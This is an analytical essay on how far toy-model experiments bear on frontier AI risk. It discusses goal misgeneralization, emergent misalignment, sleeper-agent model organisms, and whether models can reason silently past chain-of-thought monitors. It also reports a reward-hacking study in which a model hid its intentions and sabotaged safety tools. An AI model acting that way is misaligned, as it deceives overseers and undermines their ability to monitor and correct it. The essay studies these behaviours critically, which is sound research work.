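$$\Delta = \tau(a, y; \psi) - \tau(a', y'; \psi')$$

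Adding and subtracting the same quantity splits the gap into two parts:

$$\Delta = \bigl[\tau(a, y; \psi) - \tau(a', y'; \psi)\bigr] + \bigl[\tau(a', y'; \psi) - \tau(a', y'; \psi')\bigr]$$

The middle quantity, τ(a′, y′; ψ), is the result of running the toy experiment inside the frontier recipe. A developer would add sums of waves to a frontier model's training data and measure its squared error on other sums. The second bracket compares this result with the small network's, so it concerns external validity. The first compares it with the effect people care about, such as whether more varied text makes a model better at unfamiliar tasks, so it concerns construct validity. For a true proxy model, the first bracket is zero by definition. For a function-class model, both brackets are unknown, and testing larger models on the same toy functions would help estimate only the second.

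König and colleagues define external validity as strict equality between two effects. An effect measured in squared error can't literally equal one measured as a success rate, because the units differ. Most arguments from toy experiments don't need equality. It is usually enough for the frontier effect to point in the same direction and be large enough to matter, but that is still a premise, and a toy paper alone has no data on it.

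### From behaviour to harm

Suppose that a frontier model does behave as the toy network did. For that to result in serious harm that the model causes on its own initiative, at least four more things have to be true:

1. Capability: the model is able to carry out the harmful actions.
2. Disposition: it tends to carry them out in at least some of the situations it will meet.
3. Opportunity: someone gives it the access it needs, for instance to computer systems or money.
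4. Failed safeguards: monitoring, restrictions and human intervention don't stop it in time.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) similarly uses three factors: a misaligned motive, the capability to act on it, and the ability to evade monitoring. Its inspiration is criminology, where several theories explain harmful acts by a combination of motive, ability and weak control. The third factor is narrower than failed safeguards, because safeguards can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a company never switching them on.

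Someone who argues that a system will cause such harm has to defend all four premises, but refuting any one of them is enough to argue that it won't. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an argument of the second type, an "inability argument" that a system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. Someone making this argument names specific dangerous capabilities, sets a limit for each, and cites evidence that the system stays below it. People who cite toy failures as reassurance are also making an inability argument, but their evidence is much weaker because it comes from a different network doing a different task.

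A toy result usually bears on only one of the four premises. It may be evidence about capability if the network becomes incompetent outside its training data, or about disposition if the network competently follows the wrong rule. Opportunity and safeguards depend largely on decisions by the people who build and deploy a system, and a function-fitting experiment provides no information about those decisions.

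A premise list should also specify the type of harm, because the premises change with it. If a person uses a model to plan an attack, the person supplies the motive, and the relevant disposition is the model's willingness to help. If a chatbot gives a patient dangerously wrong advice, the harm comes from a lack of capability, so a failure to generalize makes that harm more likely, even if it makes deliberate sabotage less likely.

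Arguments about longer-term risk need other premises. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 argument by Dung that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Its four premises are that AI capable of this will be feasible by then, that people will build it, that some of what they build will be misaligned, and that misaligned AI will try to take power. A toy network that learned an unintended rule would lend some support to the third premise, which Dung bases on the technical difficulty of alignment, but would not be evidence for or against the other three.

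Even experiments on real language models cover only part of the chain. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. The studies concerned eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, including strategic deception and goal misgeneralization. In goal misgeneralization, a model pursues an unintended goal that happened to produce good results in training. No study had high external validity, and Uuk and colleagues rated no property "highly plausible". They rated goal misgeneralization "weakly plausible", based on evidence from narrow experiments.

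These labels grade the evidence and are not probabilities. Uuk and colleagues stress that weak evidence of a danger does not show that the danger is small. They note that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties under fully realistic conditions. They also decline to combine the eight ratings into an overall rating for loss of control, because threat models describe the properties as necessary but nobody has established that they are jointly sufficient.

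### One finding at three strengths

The list of premises grows quickly as a claim gets broader. For example, the findings of the 2023 study by Yadlowsky and colleagues can be stated as a narrow claim about small networks, a general claim about language models, or a claim about risk.

The narrow version is that, in the setups studied, a transformer with 9.5 million parameters, trained on lines and waves, made erratic predictions on some sums of the two in which both contributed substantially. Accepting this requires little more than trusting that the researchers reported their plots correctly. Even changing "some sums" to "most sums" would require an average over many sums, and preferably several training runs.

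The general version is: "What large language models can learn from their prompts depends more on what their training data cover than on a built-in tendency to generalize." The researchers suggest this with a "may". Anyone who drops the "may" takes on four premises:

- The training data caused the failure. The results of Zhang and colleagues support this, but those of Kwon and colleagues show that the absence of sums from the data can't be the whole explanation.
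- The data matter more than the design of the network. Yadlowsky and colleagues varied the data and used the same basic transformer design throughout, so they did not measure how much a different design would have helped.
- Ordinary language has counterparts to function classes and weighted sums. The researchers themselves call this unclear.
- The effect points in the same direction in a network more than 100,000 times as large, which has also gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

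The general version would not settle anything about risk even if all four claims were true, because both doubters and people worried about safety training could cite it as support.

The risk version is: "Frontier models cannot handle situations unlike their training data, so they will not cause serious harm on their own." Yadlowsky and colleagues claim nothing of the kind. To get there from their results, a doubter needs the premises of the general version and at least four more:

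- The failure is a real limit, which no change in the prompts, the training data or the size of the model would remove.
- Causing serious harm would require the model to go beyond its training data.
- The model could not make up for the limit by other means, such as writing out its reasoning, using software tools or getting help from people.
- Future models will have the same limit, for as long as the claim is supposed to hold.

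The inference depends mostly on the premise that serious harm lies beyond the training data. A frontier model's training text covers an enormous range of human activity, probably including much that someone could use to do harm. A model could depend entirely on its training data and still be dangerous if the data included such material. The 2023 experiments provide no evidence for or against the premise, because the networks were not given any text.

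Vishwarupe and colleagues use "right-scaling" to mean reducing a claim to what its evidence can support. By that standard, the narrow version of the 2023 study's claim is an established finding and the general version is a hypothesis, which is close to how the researchers worded it. The risk version would need separate evidence for nearly every premise.

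## When the small model fails, does the failure carry over?

A small model's failure on a toy task is reassuring about frontier models only if it reflects a real limit. Readers therefore need to find out whether something about the experiment caused the failure.

Two studies of chain of thought are good practice for judging whether a small model's failure carries over. Chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Developers train current models to write it because it makes them more accurate on hard problems.

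### Rotating and shifting letters

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to carry out operations on short strings of letters. Rotation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, continuing from A after Z, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Shift moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each prompt in the main experiment gives a string and names two operations. The network writes the result of the first operation, which serves as its chain of thought, and then the final answer. If the prompt is to rotate and then shift APPL, the network should write NCCY and then CCYN.

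The networks had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. A response counted as an exact match only if the written step and the final answer were both right. The results depended on which pairs of operations had appeared in training. The pairs in this table are the paper's own examples of each test:

| Test | Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pair | rotate–shift | rotate–shift | 100% |
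| New pair of familiar operations | rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | rotate–rotate | 0.01% |
| One unfamiliar operation | rotate–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% |
| Only unfamiliar operations | shift–shift | rotate–rotate | 0% |

On the new pair, the networks got the first step right every time and the final answer almost always wrong. In one example from the paper, a network trained only on rotating and then shifting was asked to rotate HUSP twice. It correctly wrote UHFC as the first step, but then shifted the letters and answered HFCU. The right answer was HUSP, because two rotations of 13 places bring every letter back to itself.

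Zhao and colleagues conclude that the networks follow the most similar pattern from training, and that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. The first claim describes their networks well. Even the 0.01% of answers that were correct were probably luck. Rotating ANAN gives NANA, and so does shifting it, so a network that wrongly shifts such a string still gets the right answer. There are 26 such strings among the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006%, which rounds to the reported 0.01%.

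The score also depends on what the researchers count. They trained a network only on rotating and then shifting, and tested it on shifting and then rotating. The network kept to its old order, so every written step was wrong and its exact-match score was zero. It would have scored 100% on final answers alone, because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result.

The failures were easy to repair. After training a network on one pair of operations, the researchers fine-tuned it on data that included a small share of examples from the pair it had failed on. Fifteen examples in 100,000 were generally enough for it to generalize quickly to that pair. The researchers call this fine-tuning a patch, which widens the training distribution slightly without giving the model any abstract reasoning ability.

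### What the training data left out

In the examples given for the two tests that scored 0%, the prompt contains a symbol for an operation that never appeared in training. Nothing in the training data links that symbol to rotating, shifting or any other operation, so a person who had studied every training example would also have had to guess. These two scores are therefore not evidence of a limit of transformers. The quick repair also seems less surprising, since a few examples are enough to show what an unknown symbol means.

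The test on a new pair is fairer, because the networks had seen both operations in both positions. But in their training data, whenever a rotation came first, a shift came second. Both "carry out whatever operation comes second" and "after a rotation, shift" fit those data. The networks behaved as if they had learned the second rule, even though they read the second symbol whenever the first operation was a shift. This is evidence about how these networks learn, but it doesn't show that a transformer can't learn the more general rule.

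An earlier experiment suggests that transformers can. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) also trained small networks to apply operations to strings of six symbols. The operations either replaced each symbol with another, as rotation does, or rearranged the symbols, as the shift does. Each prompt named five operations in a row, with five choices for each place, including doing nothing, so there were 3,125 possible sequences. After training on a small number of these, the networks generalized to many new ones, and did better when they wrote out the intermediate results. But they failed again on some sequences when the training data always put particular operations in particular places.

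So transformers can combine familiar operations in new ways if their training includes enough different combinations. In the tests above, Zhao and colleagues trained their networks on at most three pairs. Their broader view that success depends on the training data fits both experiments, but their claim that reasoning breaks down "even under moderate distribution shifts" does not hold for Ramesh and colleagues' networks.

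A third toy study, *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), suggests how much variety matters. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method. The study used two operations and trained some networks on each separately.

The GRPO study found that networks trained on two operations only separately scored 0% on tasks that combined them, and reinforcement learning made no difference. Reinforcement learning did help when the original training data included a modest share of combined tasks. A frontier model's training text almost certainly combines most common operations in many ways, so a failure caused by a total lack of combinations is unlikely to carry over.

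Some of Zhao and colleagues' other results are harder to attribute to missing information. In one test, the strings contained only familiar letters, but in an order the network had not seen, and exact match still fell from 100% to zero. Fine-tuning helped when it used strings similar to those in the test, but stopped helping when the two sets differed by three edits (single-letter changes). If missing information were the whole problem, fine-tuning should have helped with less similar strings too.

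### What the theorem shows

Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem. It says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected error on test cases, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average error on the n training examples, and B is the largest error a single case can have. Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no cases in common.

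The theorem gives an upper bound on the test error. If B is 1, the training error is zero, n is so large that the last term vanishes, and Δ is 0.1, the test error is at most 0.2. A larger Δ raises the bound, but the error doesn't have to rise with it. Even a network that makes no errors on any distribution satisfies the inequality, so the theorem can't show that networks must fail on unfamiliar cases.

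Once Δ reaches one half, the ceiling is at least B, which is already the largest possible error. In the three tests that the networks failed, no test prompt could have occurred in training, so Δ is 1 and the ceiling is at least 2B. The theorem therefore gives no information about these failures, even though it accompanies them. The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that the researchers fixed the network before drawing the training examples. A network trained on those examples may have memorized them, and its training error can then be far below its error on new cases from the same distribution.

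A second theorem, in the appendix, does state that the chance of success shrinks exponentially as a task becomes more novel. But Zhao and colleagues assume that every new letter, operation or combination multiplies the chance of success by a factor below 1, which already implies the exponential decline. Readers of papers like this should check the direction of a theorem's inequality and the assumptions behind it.

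### Goedecke's objections and the larger models

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the blogger Sean Goedecke argues that the toy task doesn't involve reasoning. He considers rotating letters computation because it follows one fixed procedure, whereas reasoning means choosing between approaches. Models that reason in practice often write "wait" and try something else, which the toy networks had no opportunity to do. This is an objection to construct validity, and the paper doesn't answer it directly. One can still reply that following a procedure reliably matters in its own right. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that people want an AI system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not they call that reasoning.

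Goedecke also objects that we can't learn anything about models with billions of parameters from a network with about 600,000. Zhao and colleagues answer this well in the final version of the paper, which covers networks up to 5,000 times that size and was published in July 2026 in the *Findings* of ACL, a major conference on language processing. Larger networks learned the training tasks faster and did better on tests close to the training data, but they failed in the same way on tests further from it. Their failure on the new pair is evidence that size alone doesn't solve the problem, though their failure on the tests with unknown symbols was inevitable.

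The researchers also fine-tuned two existing language models, Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (14 billion), on the letter tasks. Both reached 100% on familiar pairs. On new pairs, Llama scored 8.52% and Qwen 0.01%, and both scored 0% when an operation was unfamiliar. So the failure also occurs in networks already trained on language.

These tests add less evidence than the models' sizes suggest, because the fine-tuning repeated the toy experiment's narrow training in larger models. Each model trained for 24,000 steps with 128 examples per step, or about 3 million examples. Before fine-tuning, both models answered the prompts at random, so whatever they learned about the symbols came from the same incomplete data. The paper reports no test in which a model gets the rules in plain words, as it would from a user, so the results don't show whether a language model can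 rotate a string twice if someone explains how.

Another result from the same experiments supports this reading. After training on prompts with two operations, both models scored 0% on prompts with only one. A single rotation is easier than the tasks they had mastered, and both had practised it as the first step of a longer answer. They seem to have learned a rigid template for their responses, since a limit on how much reasoning they could do would have affected harder tasks first.

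Frontier models are also trained differently. Zhao and colleagues trained their models to imitate correct responses, whereas developers of frontier models add reinforcement learning. Studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model to combine skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that it does. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that it did so only when the model had already seen some combined examples. There, a model that had learned from two-part problems went on to solve problems with three to five parts, while a model that knew the individual skills but had seen no combinations did not improve.

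Finally, Goedecke complains that the paper never compares its networks with people, who also do badly outside the fields they know. This comparison matters mainly to whether the model "really" reasons, since how a frontier model will behave doesn't depend on how people behave. But it would have been a useful check on the tests, because people would also have failed the ones with unknown symbols.

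### Two facts and no written reasoning

Chain of thought matters for safety because people or other AI models can read it. If a model can't work out a harmful plan without writing it down, a monitor has a good chance of catching the plan. If it can, a harmless-looking chain of thought is much weaker evidence that the model has no such plan. Evidence that models fail without written reasoning is therefore reassuring, provided that the failure is real.

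In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024, revised 2025), Balesni, Korbak and Evans studied a very simple task, answering a question that requires two facts. For example, a model may know who performed the song *Imagine* and whom John Lennon married, but be unable to name the performer's spouse without first writing "John Lennon". When the facts are real, the model may not need to combine them, because its training text may have contained the answer to the whole question.

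So the researchers invented facts about 693 triplets, each made up of two people and a city. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. For 450 triplets, the training data contained both the separate facts and the two-step question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered with and without written reasoning to show the model what kind of answer to give. For the other 243, the data contained only the separate facts, and the researchers used the two-step questions as the test. With 30 phrasings of every question, the training data had 68,580 examples.

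Four fine-tuned models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) all learned the separate facts. They did well on the new two-step questions when they could write out the intermediate name, but no better than chance when they couldn't.

The researchers then tried to fix the failure. A transformer can use the first fact to look up the second only if it finds the first in an earlier layer. They forced Llama 3 to store the facts in that order, but accuracy stayed near chance. If order had been the only problem, the model should have got about half of the questions right from the start, because about half of the pairs of facts would have been in the right order by luck. Rewarding the model for working out the intermediate name internally didn't help either.

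Four models had failed at about the simplest silent reasoning one can ask for, and two targeted repairs had not helped. Someone who stopped there might naturally have concluded that a model needs to write down anything as complicated as a plan for sabotage, which would make monitoring very reliable.

Further experiments showed that this conclusion would have been wrong. In one, the researchers taught Llama 3 only the first fact of each pair and relied on its existing knowledge for the second. For example, it learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to name the creator of that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of facts, it answered about 20% of the two-step questions correctly without writing out the intermediate step, which was clearly above chance. It knew the second fact only about 65% of the time, so 20% is nearly a third of what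 it could have achieved. No document could have linked the invented person to Scala's creator, so the model must have combined the two facts itself.

Llama 3 also had some success when both invented facts appeared in the same training document, or in the prompt among facts about ten other triplets. The result for shared documents is weaker evidence of reasoning because, as the researchers suggest, the model may have learned a direct link from Russ to Showing from seeing the two names together. The result for prompts matters more for safety because when a model reasons about how to deceive its overseers, many of the facts it needs, such as how they are testing it, may be in the prompt.

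Balesni and colleagues call the two ways such tests can mislead "spurious failure" and "spurious success". In a spurious failure, the model fails because of the artificial setup rather than a limit of its own. The chance-level scores on two invented facts are an example if we read them as a limit on all silent reasoning. In a spurious success, the model succeeds through memory or a shortcut rather than the ability being tested. A model that has often read "John Lennon", "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" together can name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" without combining any facts.

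Nobody knows why one natural fact makes such a difference. And 20% accuracy on trivia doesn't prove that a model can plan sabotage without writing out its reasoning. The researchers recommend testing monitoring directly by giving a model a harmful task, having another model read its chain of thought, and measuring how often the monitor catches it.

### The mathematical record of 2026

People often summarise toy failures by saying that transformers can't go beyond their training data. This claim can be tested on frontier models. In 2025, experiments on small language models seemed to support it. *OMEGA* (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning made it much better at the skills it was trained on, but its accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found a similar divide in a 4-billion-parameter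 model that wrote programs to simulate bouncing objects. It solved 60–70% of problems that combined familiar features in new ways, and almost none that involved a new kind of motion.

Then frontier models began to solve famous open problems. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it used ideas from a distant field. In October, OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate solutions is as hard as solving some of the most difficult problems in computing. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, has verified the proof.

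Proofs in this area rely on codes, which write down a solution so redundantly that one can test it by reading only a few symbols. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards proving the conjecture for years, said that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She said the code was neither of the two that specialists would have expected. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her comments in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) the day after the release, when hardly anyone had had time to understand the proofs, so her view of what is new in this one is an expert's first impression.

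These results refute the claim that a language model can only reproduce solutions from its training data, because there was no proof of the conjecture to reproduce. They also show that the limits of a 7-billion-parameter model in 2025 are a poor guide to what a frontier model can do a year later. Every researcher interviewed for Quanta Magazine's essay on AI reasoning accepted that negative findings, especially on smaller open models, may not always apply to the newest models.

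A weaker claim is still tenable: models do better the more a problem resembles their training data, and even their best results recombine what they have read. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University suggests in the Quanta essay that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning. The new proof may well draw on known ideas. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists published a milestone result of their own while rumours of the AI proof were circulating, so human researchers were making progress on related questions too.

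Nobody outside OpenAI can determine how far the proof goes beyond the model's training data. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results, notes that they come from an unreleased internal model, and its training data are secret. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that, for commercial models in general, one can't measure how far a test lies from the training data without access to those data. A defender of the weaker claim can therefore answer any success by saying that the data must have contained something similar. That may be true, but the claim then fits every possible result, so we can't use it to make predictions.

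The weaker claim is also much less reassuring. If recombining known ideas is enough to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, it may be enough to do serious harm. We can't tell from the mathematical results how reliable the models are, because a list of solved problems leaves out the failed attempts. Mathematics is also unusual because a proof is either right or wrong, which gives developers a clear signal to train on. A model might do far worse at tasks without such a signal.

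### Signs that a failure comes from the setup

No single sign is conclusive, but each of these makes it more likely that a failure is an artefact:

- The training data and the prompt together don't contain enough information for a correct answer.
- The wrong answers follow a rule that fits all of the training data. An unintended rule may be a worry in itself, but it isn't evidence that the task was too hard.
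- The network also fails on easier versions of tasks that it has mastered.
- A small addition to the training data removes the failure, and the improvement extends to cases unlike the added ones. If it helps only with near-copies of the new examples, a real limit is more plausible.
- A different prompt removes the failure. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) found that small transformers were poor at connecting facts from separate training examples when they had only the question, but improved greatly with a few worked examples in the prompt.
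- The failure depends on how the model acquired its knowledge, for instance through fine-tuning on invented facts, and a frontier model would normally acquire it in another way.
- The test requires only a recombination of things the network has learned. Failures of this type have often disappeared with more varied training. Failures on tasks that require a new operation seem more stubborn: in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practice on basic skills transferred only weakly to harder tasks that needed a skill missing from the training.

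## When the small model misbehaves, does the danger carry over?

When a small network misbehaves, the researchers may have trained it to, sometimes on purpose, just as they may have unknowingly made success impossible when it fails at a task. How far the danger carries over depends on how much of the bad behaviour came from the training and how much the model added by itself.

### The coin at the end of the level

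CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents, which are models that choose actions, to play it. The agent saw the screen, and its only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generated the levels, so the agent had to learn to run and jump in general and couldn't memorize one course.

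In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the test, the researchers put it at a random reachable spot. The agent still avoided the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the training from new random weights.

A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports a rerun of the experiment. After training on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, the agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.1% of levels. However, an agent that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident, and a baseline agent got 55.5%. The difference of 3.6 percentage points may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Langosco and colleagues accounted for accidental contact by measuring how often an agent would have touched an invisible coin.

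The agent's behaviour is an example of goal misgeneralization, because it kept its skills in the new levels but pursued the wrong thing. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent dies or gets stuck. To make the distinction precise, the researchers compare two explanations of the agent's recorded moves τ:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

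Goal misgeneralization occurs if an agent earns low reward at test time and its moves are, on average, more probable for an agent pursuing some reward R than for one following a policy d that doesn't aim at anything. The first probability is averaged over all candidate rewards, weighted by their prior plausibility η. The researchers computed both probabilities for a small grid world but relied on what the agents visibly did in the video games.

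An agent can meet this definition without anything like a plan. "Move right" is closer to a habit than to the long-term aims people worry about in frontier models. Identifying the habit still took follow-up experiments, because "move to the wall" would have produced much the same behaviour. The experiments favoured "move right".

The same thing happened in other games. One agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape. Another agent trained in mazes with few keys, where it earned points for opening chests and each chest used up a key. In mazes with plenty of keys, it routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys gained it nothing.

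One objection is that the training levels never separated the coin from the end of the level, so the agent lacked information, as Zhao and colleagues' networks did with the unknown symbols. This would refute a claim that networks can't learn to pursue coins, but it does much less to weaken the worry that a correct reward can leave open what an agent learns. The researchers also didn't rig the training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which reports a successful replication, explains that the coin is at the far right by default and that only the test levels departed from the original game.

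A better reason to doubt that the danger carries over is that the misbehavior was easy to fix. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better once 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. In the replication, the agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with them spread over the last fifth of each level. A frontier model's training data are far more varied than a video game, and that variety probably breaks many accidental links of this kind.

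But the researchers knew which link to break, whereas developers of a frontier model would have to guess which of the many regularities in their data the model has learned in place of the goal. Imperfect links can also mislead an agent. In another maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region around the top right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

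The experiment shows that an agent can keep its skills in a new situation and use them for something its trainers didn't intend, even though they rewarded the right thing throughout. It doesn't show how often this happens in models trained on text, or give any reason to think the unintended goals would be harmful. Langosco and colleagues say that for an agent to fail this way, its training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the reward in training but not afterwards. Both conditions are easy to meet in practice, but they don't guarantee that an agent will learn to pursue the proxy.

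### Emergent misalignment

The coin agent learned the wrong rule for the one game it played. In emergent misalignment, a language model that learns to give one narrow kind of bad answer also behaves badly on unrelated subjects.

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect while fine-tuning models on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI paper, describes their dataset as 6,000 requests for help with Python, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4o behaved badly across a range of questions. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

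Two control experiments by Betley and colleagues help narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code isn't enough to cause the effect. Models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes didn't either, so flawed code alone isn't enough. It seems to matter that the model gives the flawed code to someone who hasn't asked for it.

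OpenAI's researchers reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and found that it isn't specific to code. They fine-tuned the model on incorrect advice, some of it obviously wrong, such as telling a person never to see a doctor, and some of it subtly wrong. Every set of incorrect advice caused more misalignment than the insecure code did. The subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than the obvious ones, which matters because a human reviewer is more likely to miss them.

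Turner and colleagues (2025) then produced emergent misalignment in models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Even the smallest is about 50 times as large as Garg and colleagues' toy transformer, and it was trained on text. Their datasets included bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. Models trained on such data can recommend self-harm or express a wish to take over the world.

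However, the effect depends on how the model is trained. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, on each of those three datasets, but mixed in ordinary chat data. On ten questions from Betley and colleagues, only one of the six resulting models was clearly misaligned, in 18% of its answers (±8 percentage points). The other five showed almost no misalignment. The paper concludes that the chat data suppressed the effect.

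A rate such as 18% also depends on the choice of questions, and picking ones that earlier models answered badly will inflate it. Models with the same average can also differ in how broadly they misbehave. A model that always answers one question in ten badly and a model that answers every question badly one time in ten both score 10%, but only the second is broadly misaligned. Some bad answers aren't evidence of a broad change because they repeat the training, as when a model trained on risky financial advice tells a user who needs quick money to gamble.

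This makes comparisons between models unreliable. It isn't obvious, for example, whether a model that often gives crude, barely coherent bad answers is more misaligned than one that occasionally gives a clever and malicious one. The claim that emergent misalignment exists still holds, because a few clearly bad answers on an unrelated subject are enough to establish it, provided the original model doesn't give them.

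The main doubt about whether this danger carries over is that the training was unrealistic. No developer would knowingly finish a chatbot's training with thousands of pieces of bad medical advice and nothing else, and the *Activation Oracles* result suggests that a realistic mixture of data would weaken the effect. The closest real case may be a business that fine-tunes a model on its own narrow dataset without noticing how poor the answers are. Scale is a lesser concern, since GPT-4o was a leading commercial model not long before the experiment.

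### Cheating in real training environments

Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, comes closer to how companies train their models. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, such as by making a program pass its tests without making it work. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that Anthropic trained an experimental model on real coding environments it had used to develop Claude. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do so.

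This answers part of the objection to the earlier experiments. Betley and colleagues wrote the bad behaviour into the training answers, whereas here it could arise from a reward that developers use. Programming tasks with imperfect tests are also much more common than datasets of bad medical advice.

Whether the result applies to released models depends on whether the model discovered the cheats on its own or with the researchers' help, whether the environments were typical or picked because they were easy to cheat in, and what else the model's training included, especially how much safety training. A reader should look up these details in any study of this kind.

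The IBTimes UK headline describes an AI "hiding dangerous intent 70% of the time". An experimental model has no ordinary users, so the figure can only come from its answers to some or all of the researchers' test prompts. We can't use it to estimate how often a released model hides anything.

### What a model organism is for

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to show an unwanted behaviour, named by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology. Researchers build them for different purposes, and much confusion comes from treating a model built for one purpose as evidence for another. *Three types of model organism*, a short post on terminology, distinguishes natural, constructed and worst-case organisms.

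A natural model organism shows that a failure can arise from plausible training, because researchers change the training in a way that a developer might. The post counts emergent misalignment from narrow fine-tuning as an example, and Anthropic's reward-hacking study is an even better one. Only natural organisms offer direct evidence that a behaviour might appear in a real model without anyone wanting it, and the strength of that evidence depends on how realistic the training is.

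For a constructed organism, researchers build the behaviour in directly, by a method that no developer would use on a product. They might give a model explicit instructions to scheme, or train it to believe false facts about its own situation. Such a model can't show that scheming arises naturally, because the researchers put it there, but it can suggest how a scheming model would behave. The post recommends building several organisms by independent methods, because a behaviour they all share is less likely to be a product of any one method.

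A worst-case organism is a model built to test a safety measure. Its makers try to create a problem at least as hard as the real one, hoping that whatever works on the organism will work on real models. Sleeper agents, which behave well until a particular trigger appears in the prompt, are a well-known example. If safety training fails to remove the triggered behaviour, we learn about the limits of safety training, but the failure isn't evidence that ordinary training creates sleeper agents.

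One reader of the post objected that constructed and worst-case organisms are hard to tell apart, since researchers directly train the behaviour into both. The author replied that a constructed organism has to resemble the real case, whereas a worst-case organism only has to be difficult. Another reader thought that hoping an organism is harder than reality was bad security practice, and argued that organisms can show that a failure exists but can never rule one out. The author answered that researchers need good reasons to believe the organism is harder. In 2026, several groups examined whether researchers have such reasons.

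### Doubts about the organisms

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters how researchers plant a behaviour. The researchers gave models of about 1 billion parameters one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They planted each quirk by seven methods. Six of these fine-tune a finished model on example conversations, on invented documents that describe the quirk, or on pairs of answers with one marked as better, each with or without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh, which is more realistic, works the quirk into the preference data from the model's original training. This is possible because the developers of one of the models, OLMo 2, have published their data.

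The number of variants rose from 54 in Szablewski and colleagues' earlier abstract to 61 in the later version. The researchers also trained 96 student models to imitate the outputs of a teacher model with a quirk. Each student had a different base model from its teacher, which rules out subliminal learning, the transfer of traits through seemingly unrelated data.

They then tried to detect the quirks with tools that read a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. A quirk that shows up more often is easier to find, so they adjusted the training until nearly all variants with the same quirk showed it about equally often. One of the tools is the activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. The table gives the average share of attempts in which an investigator who didn't know the quirk identified it with the oracle's help:

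| Models | Quirk identified |
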